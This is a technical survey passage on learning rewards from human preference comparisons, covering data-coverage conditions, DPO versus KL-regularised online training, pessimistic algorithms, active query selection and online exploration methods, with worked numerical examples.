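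This guarantee seems to contradict the impossibility result. Differences in how the papers sample trajectories can't explain the apparent conflict. Ren and Xie draw both trajectories in a pair from the same distribution, while Zhan and colleagues allow two different ones, but the trajectories in the impossibility result's example also come from a single distribution. The form of the reward can't explain it either, because the reward is a sum over steps in both results.

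The difference appears to come from how the data arise. Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy produced the dataset, so each action depends only on the current state and the step number. The impossible example has only one state, so a Markov policy would have to choose the last action independently of the one before. If it took each action half the time, a quarter of the trajectories would end with 1, 1 and another quarter with 2, 2. People would prefer 1, 1 to 1, 2 in 73% of comparisons under A and 27% under B, so enough answers would reveal the true reward. In the impossible data, by contrast, each trajectory's second-to-last action determines its last one.

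A lemma that Ren and Xie use for their upper bounds supports this explanation. Let g(s, a) be the error of a learned reward at a single step. If a Markov policy μ generated the data, then for any policy π

(average total error under π)² ≤ H × C × (average squared total error under μ),

where C is the step coefficient for π. In the example, suppose the learner mistakes A for B. The error is 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2, so a policy that always takes action 1 has a total error of 2. Under the Markov version of the data, the average squared error is 2, and the inequality holds because 4 is less than 2 × 2 × 2. In the impossible data, the two errors cancel in every trajectory. The right-hand side is then 0, and the inequality fails.

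The lemma also bounds C_r, the coefficient in Zhan and colleagues' Theorem 1. If both trajectories and the reference come from the same Markov policy and rewards add up over steps, then C_r ≤ √(HC/2). For the ten-step task, this bound is 3.2 and the exact value is 2.2. So under these conditions, step coverage also makes FREEHAND's guarantee useful. This conclusion is an inference from the two sets of assumptions, and it doesn't show which other kinds of data would work.

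The Markov assumption can easily fail in practice, because many datasets pool trajectories from several policies. If one Markov policy always takes action 1 and then action 2, and another does the reverse, an equal mixture of their trajectories is exactly the impossible dataset, which is not Markov.

The assumption always holds for language models, because the state is the entire text so far and any source of text chooses the next token based on that state. But it gives no advantage. At the last token, the state and action together make up the whole response, so the step coefficient is at least as large as the trajectory coefficient.

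The guarantee from step coverage also requires the return to be a sum over steps. Ren and Xie consider tasks where a trajectory succeeds only if every step succeeds, and the dataset records the overall outcome. Any offline algorithm may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when the step coefficient is at most 2.

### What DPO leaves undetermined

Methods that train a policy directly on comparisons can need much wider coverage than either pessimistic algorithm. Song and colleagues prove that offline contrastive methods such as DPO converge to the best policy only if the data cover every possible policy, a condition called global coverage. They also show that online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only partial coverage, meaning coverage of policies close enough to the reference. Online training samples new responses from the current policy, but people don't have to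 judge them.

A prompt with three possible responses shows the difference. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 49.5% each and C a probability of 1%. People compare only A and B, and prefer A 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO fits these answers perfectly if the policy makes A 2.72 times as likely as B. Both of these policies do so:

| Policy | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
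|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72.4% | 26.6% | 1% | 0.11 |
| Second | 0.73% | 0.27% | 99% | 4.5 |

The DPO loss is the same for both, because the probability of C doesn't affect it. DPO's formula uses the reference policy only to score the responses in the dataset, so the loss doesn't penalise a policy for moving nearly all its probability to C.

Online reinforcement learning penalizes KL divergence from the reference over everything the policy produces. If the reward model's scores lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy's divergence is at most R/β, since a larger penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward over the reference. With R = 1 and β = 1, this rules out the second policy. The data then need to cover only policies within this bound. That coverage is still an assumption, because a policy can make a very rare response much more likely with only a small increase in KL divergence.

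Song and colleagues use this analysis to design hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). HyPO minimises the DPO loss on the existing comparisons plus a KL penalty estimated from responses sampled from the current policy. It needs no new human labels or separate reward model. In the example, the added penalty would favour the first policy. HyPO performed better than DPO in their language model experiments, which supports the theory, but the improvement could have had causes other than coverage.

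HyPO learns nothing about the quality of C. The added penalty would limit the probability the policy gives C even if C were the best response.

### Pessimism that a computer can run

FREEHAND's final step is computationally hard in general, because it searches over all policies and, for each one, over all rewards in the confidence set. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the confidence set with a penalty. Training then adjusts the policy to increase its lead over the reference, while adjusting the reward function to reduce that lead without making the recorded answers too improbable. Both can be neural networks updated with ordinary gradient steps.

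APPO, the algorithm in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also treats learning as a game between a policy and a model. It is computationally efficient, needs no explicit confidence set, and has a proven bound on the number of comparisons it requires. The bound assumes trajectory coverage and suitable function classes. On simulated continuous-control tasks, APPO performed about as well as the best existing methods. These results show that an algorithm with a guarantee can perform competitively, but not that APPO's form of pessimism is better than the alternatives.

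Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, sets up a similar game. In each round, it chooses a reward function and a critic, which estimates future returns. It chooses them to make the current policy's lead over the data as small as possible while staying consistent with the comparisons and the observed transitions. The policy then shifts towards the actions the critic rates highest. After the last round, OPAC picks a policy at random from all the rounds. The guarantee assumes that the algorithm finds the best reward function and critic exactly in each round, which may be difficult with neural networks.

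Zhu and colleagues regard the KL penalty in InstructGPT as another way to introduce pessimism, and see their analysis as a theoretical reason for using it. The resemblance is loose, because the penalty depends on how likely a response is under the reference policy, whereas a pessimistic score depends on how well the comparisons determine the response's reward. If the compared responses came from other models, a response could be likely under the reference policy but very unlike any that people judged, and the KL penalty would do little to discourage it.

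### The cost of pessimism

If the best policy lies outside the data, C_r can be infinite, and Theorem 1 then doesn't guarantee a policy close to the best one. The chosen policy should still be at least as good as the reference, but it may be no better. In the impossible example above, FREEHAND chooses a policy with a return of 1 under both A and B, although the best policy would have a return of 2.

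An algorithm that guessed the reward and acted on the guess would get a return of 2 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. With even odds, its average return would also be 1, so pessimism would only remove the risk. But if a neural network's inductive bias led it to the right reward 90% of the time, guessing would return 1.8 on average, 0.8 more than pessimism. Pessimism therefore loses more return the more reliably a reward model extrapolates, because it ignores the model's predictions wherever the data permit a worse answer.

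The parameter ζ sets the size of the confidence set, which controls how cautious FREEHAND is. A large set makes the algorithm stay close to the data, while a very small one makes it behave like the greedy algorithm. The theory specifies ζ only up to an unknown constant, so users have to choose it, and they may not be able to tell from a fixed set of comparisons whether their choice was too cautious.

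A few comparisons of the right kind can help more than any change to the algorithm. In the impossibility example, if people made eleven comparisons between a trajectory ending in 1, 1 and one ending in 1, 2, the majority answer would identify the true reward with a probability of about 95%.

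## Choosing which pairs to show from a fixed pool

Eleven comparisons settle the impossibility example only because we already know which two trajectories to compare. In practice, researchers have a pool of recorded segments and can get answers about only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. A thousand segments make almost half a million pairs. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which pairs to show, usually taking earlier answers into account. Drawing pairs at random is simpler and often surprisingly hard to improve on.

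### Which pairs add a direction

In the five-action task, the first two queries fixed R2 − R3 and R1 − R4, which settled the 14 pairs in their span out of 105. The table shows what a third query would do:

| Third query | Difference it measures | Pairs settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) and (1,3) again | R2 − R3 | 14 |
| (2,5) and (3,5) | R2 − R3 | 14 |
| (5,3) and (1,3) | R5 − R1 | 33 |
| (1,3) and (2,3) | R1 − R2 | 51 |

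Repeating a query makes a known difference more precise but adds no new direction. Comparing (2,5) with (3,5) also adds none, even though action 5 is new, because action 5 is in both trajectories and cancels. Comparing (1,3) with (2,3) adds R1 − R2, which settles the choice between (1,4) and (2,3). Comparing (5,3) with (1,3) adds R5 − R1, which brings in action 5. If people answer these last two queries, all 105 pairs are settled and the rewards are determined up to a constant added to all five.

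If the agent never took action 5 during recording, the pool has 10 segments and 45 pairs, and comparing (1,3) with (2,3) determines the outcome of every one. But no choice of pairs from this pool can reveal anything about R5, so a reward model has to extrapolate to action 5.

Answers about the pool also determine how a few pairs outside it compare, such as (1,5) and (2,5), because we assumed that a return is a sum of rewards for single actions. Without that assumption, we could learn nothing about other segments from those answers.

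Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply the same reasoning to linear rewards. An algorithm that has to get every pair in the pool right can't leave out any direction the pool contains. Their guarantee also covers only pairs in the pool. With high probability, the algorithm predicts the better response in every pair it could have chosen.

### Disagreement and information gain

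Many selection rules use an ensemble of reward models fitted to the same answers. The simplest rule shows the pair on which the models disagree most. This is the pair with the largest variance in the predicted answer, which is f(1 − f) when a fraction f of the models predict that people will prefer the first segment. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by disagreement in 2017.

An answer can be hard to predict because we don't know the reward, or because the two segments are nearly equal and people choose between them almost at random. Only uncertainty about the reward is a reason to ask. Expected information gain separates the two:

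gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ).

Here pₘ is the probability that model m gives to the first segment winning, p̄ is the average of these probabilities, and H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the answer in bits. H(p̄) measures the total uncertainty about the answer, and the average of H(pₘ) measures the noise that would remain even if we knew which model was right. The difference between the two is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters, as Zhou and Biyik (2026) explain in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

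Some made-up predictions show how the rules differ:

| Predictions of the models | Disagreement | Entropy of the answer | Expected noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 55%, half 45% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Half 95%, half 5% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| All 95% | 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

When all the models predict 50%, they agree that the two segments have equal returns, so the answer is a coin toss and nobody learns anything from it. A rule that picks the pair with the highest entropy can't distinguish this case from one where half the models predict 95% and half predict 5%, because the average prediction is 50% in both. Scoring pairs by how much the models disagree about which segment is better does distinguish them. However, it gives the same score to a pair where half the models predict 55% and half predict 45%, although the information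 gain is about 100 times smaller than with 95% and 5%.

All of these scores can mislead if the models make the same mistake. In the CoinRun example, a model that starts with both weights at 0 ends up giving the coin and the right-hand end the same reward. If every model in the ensemble starts that way, they all predict 50% when a segment with only the coin is compared with a segment with only the end. The calculated information gain is then 0, so the algorithm treats the pair as a known tie, even though the answer would show which of the two people care about. Random starting weights make such perfect agreement unlikely in neural networks, but their shared inductive bias can still lead them to agree on reward differences that the comparisons haven't determined.

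### Optimal experimental design

If the reward is linear in known features, we can calculate the uncertainty directly. Let x be the feature difference of a pair and p the predicted probability that the first segment wins. The answers so far give an information matrix

A = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. The standard error of the predicted difference in return for a pair x is then approximately

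s(x) = √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

The largest-uncertainty rule shows the pair with the largest s(x). A D-optimal rule instead makes the determinant of A as large as possible, which makes the volume of the confidence ellipsoid around the estimated weights as small as possible. One answer about pair x multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) s(x)².

The two rules therefore differ only in the factor p(1 − p), which lowers the score of pairs whose answers are easy to predict. If the uncertainty about the weights is small and roughly Gaussian, half the natural logarithm of this expression also approximates the information gain, so the criteria often favour similar pairs.

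In the five-action task, suppose that people have answered each of the first two queries 100 times. With λ = 0.01, which amounts to an initial uncertainty of about 10 in each reward, the scores are:

| Next query | s(x) | Increase in determinant |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) and (1,3) again | 0.23 | 1.01 times |
| (1,3) and (2,3) | 10.0 | 24.5 times |
| (5,3) and (1,3) | 12.2 | 30.5 times |

Both rules reject the repeated query. Of the other two queries, they rank the one with action 5 higher, even though comparing (1,3) with (2,3) would settle more pairs. The rules measure uncertainty about the rewards, not how many comparisons we could predict afterwards.

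Zhao and Jun object that these rules spend answers on pairs whose winner is already clear. Suppose the confidence interval for one difference in return runs from 2 to 6, and for another from −0.5 to 0.7. The first interval is wider, but only the second leaves any doubt about which segment is better. Their greedy algorithm shows the pair with the largest value of

D(x) − |estimated difference|,

where D(x) is half the width of the interval. The scores here are −2 and 0.5, so the algorithm asks about the second pair.

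In one of their examples, each of d pairs measures a separate direction. The difference in return is 1 in all but one pair, where it is a small number ε. The largest-uncertainty rule needs on the order of d/ε² answers to find the better segment in every pair, because it spreads the answers almost evenly across the pairs. The greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the largest-uncertainty rule needs 10,000 answers and the greedy rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

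The reduction in answers depends on the goal being to find the right winner in every pair. Even the greedy rule uses about half of its 200 answers on the near-tie, where a mistake lowers the return by only 0.1. Someone who wants a good policy might prefer to leave that pair unsettled.

Choosing pairs based on earlier answers also complicates the statistics, because the confidence bounds that Zhao and Jun use assume that the choice doesn't depend on the answers. Their other algorithm, which has the guarantee, therefore collects a second set of answers from people to all of its chosen queries and fits the final reward model only to the new answers.

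### When chosen pairs beat random ones

Random choice works well when many pairs contain a missing direction. After the first two queries in the five-action task, 91 of the 105 pairs would add one, so a random pair has an 87% chance of doing so. If only one pair in a thousand did, 60 random queries would have a 6% chance of including such a pair. Active selection can help much more in that case, if the algorithm can identify the useful pairs.

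A poor rule for choosing pairs can do worse than choosing at random. Zhao and Jun built a pool of 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had clear winners and varied directions, and the other 40 were near-ties that shared a single extra direction. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference, concentrated on the near-ties and neglected the other directions. It established the winner in significantly fewer pairs than any other method, including random choice. Zhao and Jun's design algorithm did best, both with about 10,000 answers and with 20,000.

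For neural networks, the benefit depends on how the algorithm represents uncertainty. Zhou and Biyik compared five methods on 12 simulated control tasks. Each task had a pool of 150,000 pairs, of which the algorithm could ask about 60 after a warm-up of 8. A simulated judge answered according to the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers measured how quickly the reward model's log-likelihood on test pairs improved, using the normalised area under its learning curve:

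| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain over random queries | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Gaussian around the best-fitting parameters | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of last-layer parameters | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Kalman filter on 200 combinations of parameters | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Randomly switching off parts of one network | −0.02 | 0.825 |

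All five used information gain, and three benefited significantly from it. The Kalman filter, Zhou and Biyik's own method, updates a Gaussian belief after each answer. It hardly benefited from choosing its queries, but even with random ones it beat the ensemble with chosen queries by about 0.04. For this budget, learning better from each answer could matter more than choosing better queries.

The choice of criterion also mattered. With disagreement or entropy in place of information gain, active selection didn't improve the Kalman filter or last-layer sampling. When Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated judge with crowd-sourced human answers, none of the five methods did better with actively selected queries than with random ones. None fitted the human answers well, and Zhou and Biyik think this is because the annotators had different preferences. This is a serious limitation, since the method's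 purpose is to choose questions for people.

A wrong starting belief can also waste queries. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may carefully avoid a laptop but pay little attention to the robot's distance from a person. Standard active learning starts from what the demonstrations seem to imply about both features, so it may begin with a confident but wrong estimate of how much distance from the person matters.

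Their method first sorts the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps the belief about the well-taught features, discards it for the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are near zero. The unchanged information-gain criterion then favours pairs that differ in the neglected features. In simulations with 10 demonstrations, the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest earned an average of 13.0% more reward than under standard active selection after five queries, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in one configuration.

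Merker and colleagues also told people which feature the robot was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, both the corrected belief and the explanation significantly improved the learned reward after ten queries per task. In simulation, however, explanations could eventually hurt learning. Standard active learning levelled off lower with them than without them. If people judge only by distance from the person, for example, their answers can't show how they would trade that distance against keeping the cup upright.

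### Choosing from fresh responses

For language models, the pool is often not fixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested pair selection in online DPO, where the current policy writes new responses at every step and an automatic judge labels some of the pairs. The models had up to 7 billion parameters, and the judges ranged from a small reward model to GPT-5. Success meant a high win rate against the starting model.

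Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, model and judge that Oh and colleagues tested. With GPT-5 as the judge and Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, random selection won 54.7% of comparisons and active selection won 49.0%. Active selection also took 20 times as long per training cycle. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses from a capable model are already so informative that choosing among them adds little.

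That would fit the counting argument above, but the active rule is an odd test of it. The rule picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. A large gap means the model already predicts a clear winner, so p(1 − p) is small and the answer will probably add little information. The result is good evidence against this rule, but much weaker evidence against information gain or D-optimal design, which the experiments didn't include.

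Oh and colleagues found that active selection helped most clearly in runs prone to collapse. When they trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. But when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions with the weakest judge, active selection lowered the same average by 9.4 points and random selection raised it by 1.1. Each average comes from only three runs, which vary so much that a single collapsed run could explain either difference.

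### Accuracy outside the pool

Most of these tests give little evidence of how accurate the learned reward is for behaviour outside the pool. Zhou and Biyik drew their 3,000 test pairs from the same recorded trajectories as the pool. Merker and colleagues tested on separate trajectories, but generated them the same way as those in the queries. Oh and colleagues didn't measure the learned reward's accuracy. Their benchmarks would show whether the policy had stopped working, but not whether the reward was inaccurate for unusual responses.

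Zhou and Biyik trained policies on their learned rewards. These policies earned similar true returns regardless of which method had produced the reward and whether that method had chosen its queries, so better predictions on test pairs brought no visible improvement in behaviour. However, the policies learned entirely from recorded trajectories, so they had little chance to exploit reward errors far from the data.

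Zhao and Jun came closest to testing a learned reward outside the pool. They used a frozen language model to convert the responses in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset into features, then fitted a linear reward to comparisons chosen in batches of 50. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, their greedy rule consistently produced a more accurate reward than random choice and four other rules did. D-optimal selection did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up.

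They then had a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write eight new responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and used each learned reward to pick the best. Two independent reward models scored the chosen responses. The greedy rule had higher average scores than all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. So the advantage carried over to responses from another source, at least as measured by automatic scoring. But picking the best of eight is weak optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 1.2. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 candidates, where a reward model's rare mistakes have far more influence.

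A selection rule can find rare clips only if they are already in the pool. In Christiano and colleagues' Pong experiment with comparisons from early play, a good rule might have picked the few clips in which the agent won a point. But it couldn't have picked the endless volleys that the trained agents later produced, because no agent had played them yet.

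## Collecting new trajectories to compare as the policy changes

An algorithm that can act in the environment or simulate it can produce behaviour like the endless volleys in Pong while people are still answering questions. Including these new trajectories in the comparisons enlarges the support of the comparison distribution. But there are far more possible behaviours than anyone could judge, and researchers disagree about which ones to ask people about.

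### Exploring first and asking once

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm called REGIME that explores the whole feature space before anyone answers a question. Their earlier algorithm, FREEHAND, needs data that already cover a good policy, whereas REGIME builds the coverage itself. It assumes Bradley-Terry answers and a reward that is linear in d known features. It has five steps:

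1. Act in the environment without any reward, and learn a model of its transitions.
2. Use the model to find the two policies whose average features differ most in directions that earlier pairs measured poorly. Add the pair to a list and repeat until the list has N pairs.
3. Run both policies of each pair once in the real environment.
4. Ask people to compare the N resulting pairs of trajectories.
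5. Fit the reward by maximum likelihood and choose the policy with the highest predicted return.

Step 2 applies the largest-uncertainty rule to policies instead of recorded clips. In the five-action task, REGIME would run a policy that takes action 5 and another that doesn't, and people would compare the resulting trajectories.

By Theorem 1, the chosen policy is within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ if N is at least of order

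λκ²B²R²H⁴d² ln(1/δ) / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps, R and B limit the lengths of the feature and weight vectors at each step, and κ again measures how weakly preferences respond to differences in return. The constant λ must be at least 4HR². Halving ε therefore takes four times as many answers, and doubling the length of the task takes at least 32 times as many. With ten steps, ten features, vectors no longer than 1, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the expression comes to about 100 billion, so it is more useful for showing how the cost grows than for planning a study.

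The number of answers people have to give doesn't depend on how complicated the environment's transitions are. Complicated transitions add work only to step 1, which doesn't involve people. The same trajectories can be reused for other rewards that are linear in the same features, although people have to judge them again.

Step 2 is hard to compute. Ordinary planning can work backwards from the last time step, choosing the best action in each state, because the return is a sum of rewards. The distance between two policies' features is not such a sum, so whether an action increases it depends on what the policies do at other time steps. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that maximising this kind of distance is computationally intractable even when the states and actions fit in a table.

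REGIME also chooses all its pairs before collecting any answers. In the five-action task, it would keep measuring the reward of action 3 even after a few answers could have shown that action 2 is better.

### Asking while the policy learns

Akrour and colleagues' APRIL, from 2012, was an early system that collected an expert's rankings during learning. Each ranking influenced which behaviour the expert saw next, so the comparisons shifted towards better behaviour as the search progressed. Christiano and colleagues' system also collected comparisons during learning, on a larger scale, and its policies performed much worse when the comparisons came only from early play.

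A policy that simply maximises the current learned reward may never try behaviour that the reward underrates. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a bonus for uncertainty. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward networks on the same answers and gives the agent

mean prediction + β × standard deviation of the predictions

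at each step. The weight β shrinks exponentially during training.

Suppose the networks all predict 0.6 for one action, but predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for another. The second action has a lower mean, 0.5, but a standard deviation of 0.33. With β = 0.5 its total is 0.66, so the agent tries it and people may judge it. With β = 0.1 its total is 0.53, so the agent prefers the first action.

Coste and colleagues do the opposite and subtract a penalty from the reward when the estimates in their ensemble differ. A bonus for disagreement can make sense while people are still comparing trajectories, because trying an action whose estimates differ can lead to a comparison that resolves the difference. Once people stop comparing trajectories, the action carries the same risk but can't lead to new feedback, so a penalty can make sense instead.

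Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE, a method that pretrains the agent to visit varied states before asking anything. A scripted judge compared segments of simulated robot-arm movements without mistakes. These are some of the success rates, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 2 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
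| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |
| Door Unlock | 5,000 | 66% ± 42 | 80% ± 40 |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% ± 20 | 100% ± 0 |

The differences all favour RUNE, but they are fragile. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give a result of exactly 80% ± 40, so a single run could explain the gain on Sweep Into with 10,000 answers.

The algorithm in Wu and Sun (2023), *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, explores by adding random noise to the fitted reward weights, with more noise in directions that the answers have measured poorly. The noisy reward is still a sum over steps, so ordinary planning can find a good policy for it. The algorithm then compares a trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. If both trajectories came from the same policy, they would become more alike as the policy settled, and comparing them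 would reveal little.

The algorithm doesn't ask about every pair. It imagines drawing two reward functions from its current distribution and calculates how much they would disagree, on average, about the difference in return. It asks only if this number exceeds a threshold. For Gaussian noise of scale σ, the expected disagreement is

(2σ/√π) × s(x),

where s(x) is the uncertainty from the largest-uncertainty rule, without the factor p(1 − p). After m answers about the same difference, s(x) is about 1/√m. With σ = 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm would ask about that difference roughly 127 times and then stop. A higher threshold saves answers, but leaves larger errors that can lower the agent's return. Wu and Sun prove that their trade-off between the two is close to the best possible.

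Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm uses the same kind of randomness and works with any standard reinforcement learning method. Each round, it fits the reward, draws a random reward from a distribution around the fit, trains a policy on that draw, and compares a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. In the five-action task, after many answers to the first two queries, almost every draw would rank action 2 above action 3 and action 1 above action 4. The rewards drawn for actions 1, 2 and 5 would still vary widely, so each of these actions would sometimes have the highest reward. The algorithm would soon try action 5 without asking many questions about actions 3 and 4.

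Schlaginhaufen and colleagues bound the total return that the agent loses while learning, compared with always following the best policy. Over T rounds with d features, this loss is at most of order √(κd³T), ignoring logarithmic factors. Wu and Sun's bound is d³√(κT). With ten features, the factor that depends on d is about 32 in the first bound and 1,000 in the second. However, the first bound assumes a subroutine that can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward, whereas Wu and Sun prove theirs for environments with linear structure.

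Training a policy between questions would leave people waiting. A second version of the algorithm therefore uses randomised exploration to gather a batch of trajectory pairs, selects the most informative ones with optimal experimental design, and lets people compare them in parallel. In Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' experiments, it needed significantly fewer questions to perform about as well as the first version.

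### Asking about imagined behaviour

All these methods have to carry out a behaviour before people can judge it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, generate imaginary trajectories instead. Their method, ReQueST, uses a model of the environment's starting states and transitions. An optimiser searches for trajectories of four kinds:

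- those on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most
- those with the highest predicted reward, to catch behaviour that the model overrates
- those with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour
- those least like anything people have already labelled

The search also favours trajectories that are likely under the environment model, weighting their log-likelihood by λ. People label each step as good, neutral or unsafe rather than giving preferences, although Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could also work in principle.

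The queries with the highest predicted reward address extrapolation most directly. Random sampling will rarely find the chatbot's overrated emoji answer, but a successful search for the highest learned reward could find it immediately because, like policy training, it seeks out answers that the learned reward function scores highly.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a map and avoid a trap. The initial demonstrations contained neutral states in the lower left and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated that states even further in that direction were good, so it rated states in the far corner highest. A simulated user labelled those states neutral, and the model later rated states inside the goal highest.

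ReQueST helped most when the agent faced a new situation. The agent started far from the trap in training, but in the test it started near the trap and had to go around it. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines that used feedback only on real trajectories from the training environment identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. When the test used the training environment instead, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse.

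The evidence for the individual kinds of query is mixed. On the map, leaving out the highest-reward queries didn't hurt performance, but leaving out the most uncertain ones did. In a car-racing game, leaving out the lowest-reward queries hurt most, because the car rarely drove off the road unless an algorithm searched for such behaviour.

### Wide coverage or current behaviour

Asking about a wide range of behaviour can waste answers, because most possible behaviour is bad and a sensible policy will never show it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that many methods have this problem. They use "query-policy misalignment" for questions about behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to produce. Answers to these questions may improve the reward model on average without helping the current policy improve.

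Their method, QPA, usually draws its questions at random from the agent's ten most recent trajectories. The other methods look further afield:

| Method | Behaviour it tries to cover | When people answer |
|---|---|---|
| REGIME | Every direction in the feature space | Once, after exploration |
| RUNE | Behaviour with high or disputed rewards | During training |
| Wu and Sun | Behaviour that might be optimal | When the reward draws disagree enough |
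| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | Behaviour that might be optimal | Every round, or in batches |
| ReQueST | Uncertain, extreme and novel imagined behaviour | Before deployment |
| QPA | What the agent does now | During training |

Hu and colleagues first tested the idea on a simple navigation task, using only eight answers. Random selection and selection by disagreement mostly chose segments that the current policy would rarely produce. Asking about recent segments gave much better results.

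They then compared QPA with PEBBLE, which chose segments by disagreement, on simulated robots. A script that knew the true reward gave the answers. These are true returns with standard deviations over five runs:

| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
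| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |

QPA also trains the agent more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled segment into many shorter ones, so its gains can't be attributed to its choice of questions alone. But when Hu and colleagues changed only the choice of questions in PEBBLE, performance improved considerably on the three tasks they tried. In another test, drawing 20% or 50% of QPA's questions from the agent's whole history made results worse.

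That last test is weaker evidence against exploration than it seems, because the agent's history consists of behaviour it has already tried and mostly abandoned, whereas REGIME, RUNE and ReQueST search for behaviour missing from the comparisons. RUNE and QPA could be used together, since RUNE changes what the agent does and QPA draws comparisons from the agent's most recent behaviour.

Hu and colleagues support their approach with an error bound. If the reward model's average error on the states and actions the current policy visits is at most ε, and the estimated Q-function has an average error of at most α under the learned reward, then the total error in the Q-function is at most

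ε/(1 − γ) + α,

also averaged over those visits. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 can contribute up to 1. The bound shows why accuracy near the current policy matters, but it covers no other policy. A reward model could still greatly overrate the left-hand lane while the agent keeps to the right. If the agent later moves left, people can correct the mistake only if they are still answering. In some of the quadruped experiments, QPA's agents learned faster at first than agents trained on the true reward, but stopped improving after the answers ended.

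Narrow data may also produce a reward that trains new agents badly, as in McKinney and colleagues' experiments with frozen rewards. QPA's tests measured only the agent that trained alongside the reward model, so they could not reveal this problem. ReQueST's results fit the same pattern, since wide coverage helped only when the starting point changed. When answers are scarce, asking about trajectories near the current policy is therefore a good way to improve one agent in one environment, but a reward for new agents or environments needs wider data.

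### How new comparisons can improve coverage

In some cases, comparing trajectories from the current policy gradually provides the coverage needed to find the best policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this for preferences between language model responses in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round of the DPO procedure they study, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge compares them, and DPO fits a new policy to the judge's preferences. The best policy here is the one that maximises the true reward minus a KL penalty for diverging from the initial policy.

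The proof assumes that a policy's log-probabilities are linear in known features, up to a constant for each prompt. Let r be the distance between the current policy's weights and the target's. Kim and colleagues measure coverage with a number C that compares how much the features vary under the two policies. C is at most e^(2r), so the guaranteed coverage improves as the policy moves closer to the target. Better coverage makes the next batch of answers more informative, which moves the policy even closer.

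A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the distance after each round is √(C/n), where n = 1,600 is the number of answers per round, and C equals its upper limit:

| Round | Distance before | C | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 1.1 | 0.026 |

The three rounds use 4,800 answers. If all 4,800 pairs had come from the initial policy, C would have stayed at 403 and the final distance would have been 0.29. Reaching a distance of 0.026 with pairs from the initial policy would take about 600,000 answers.

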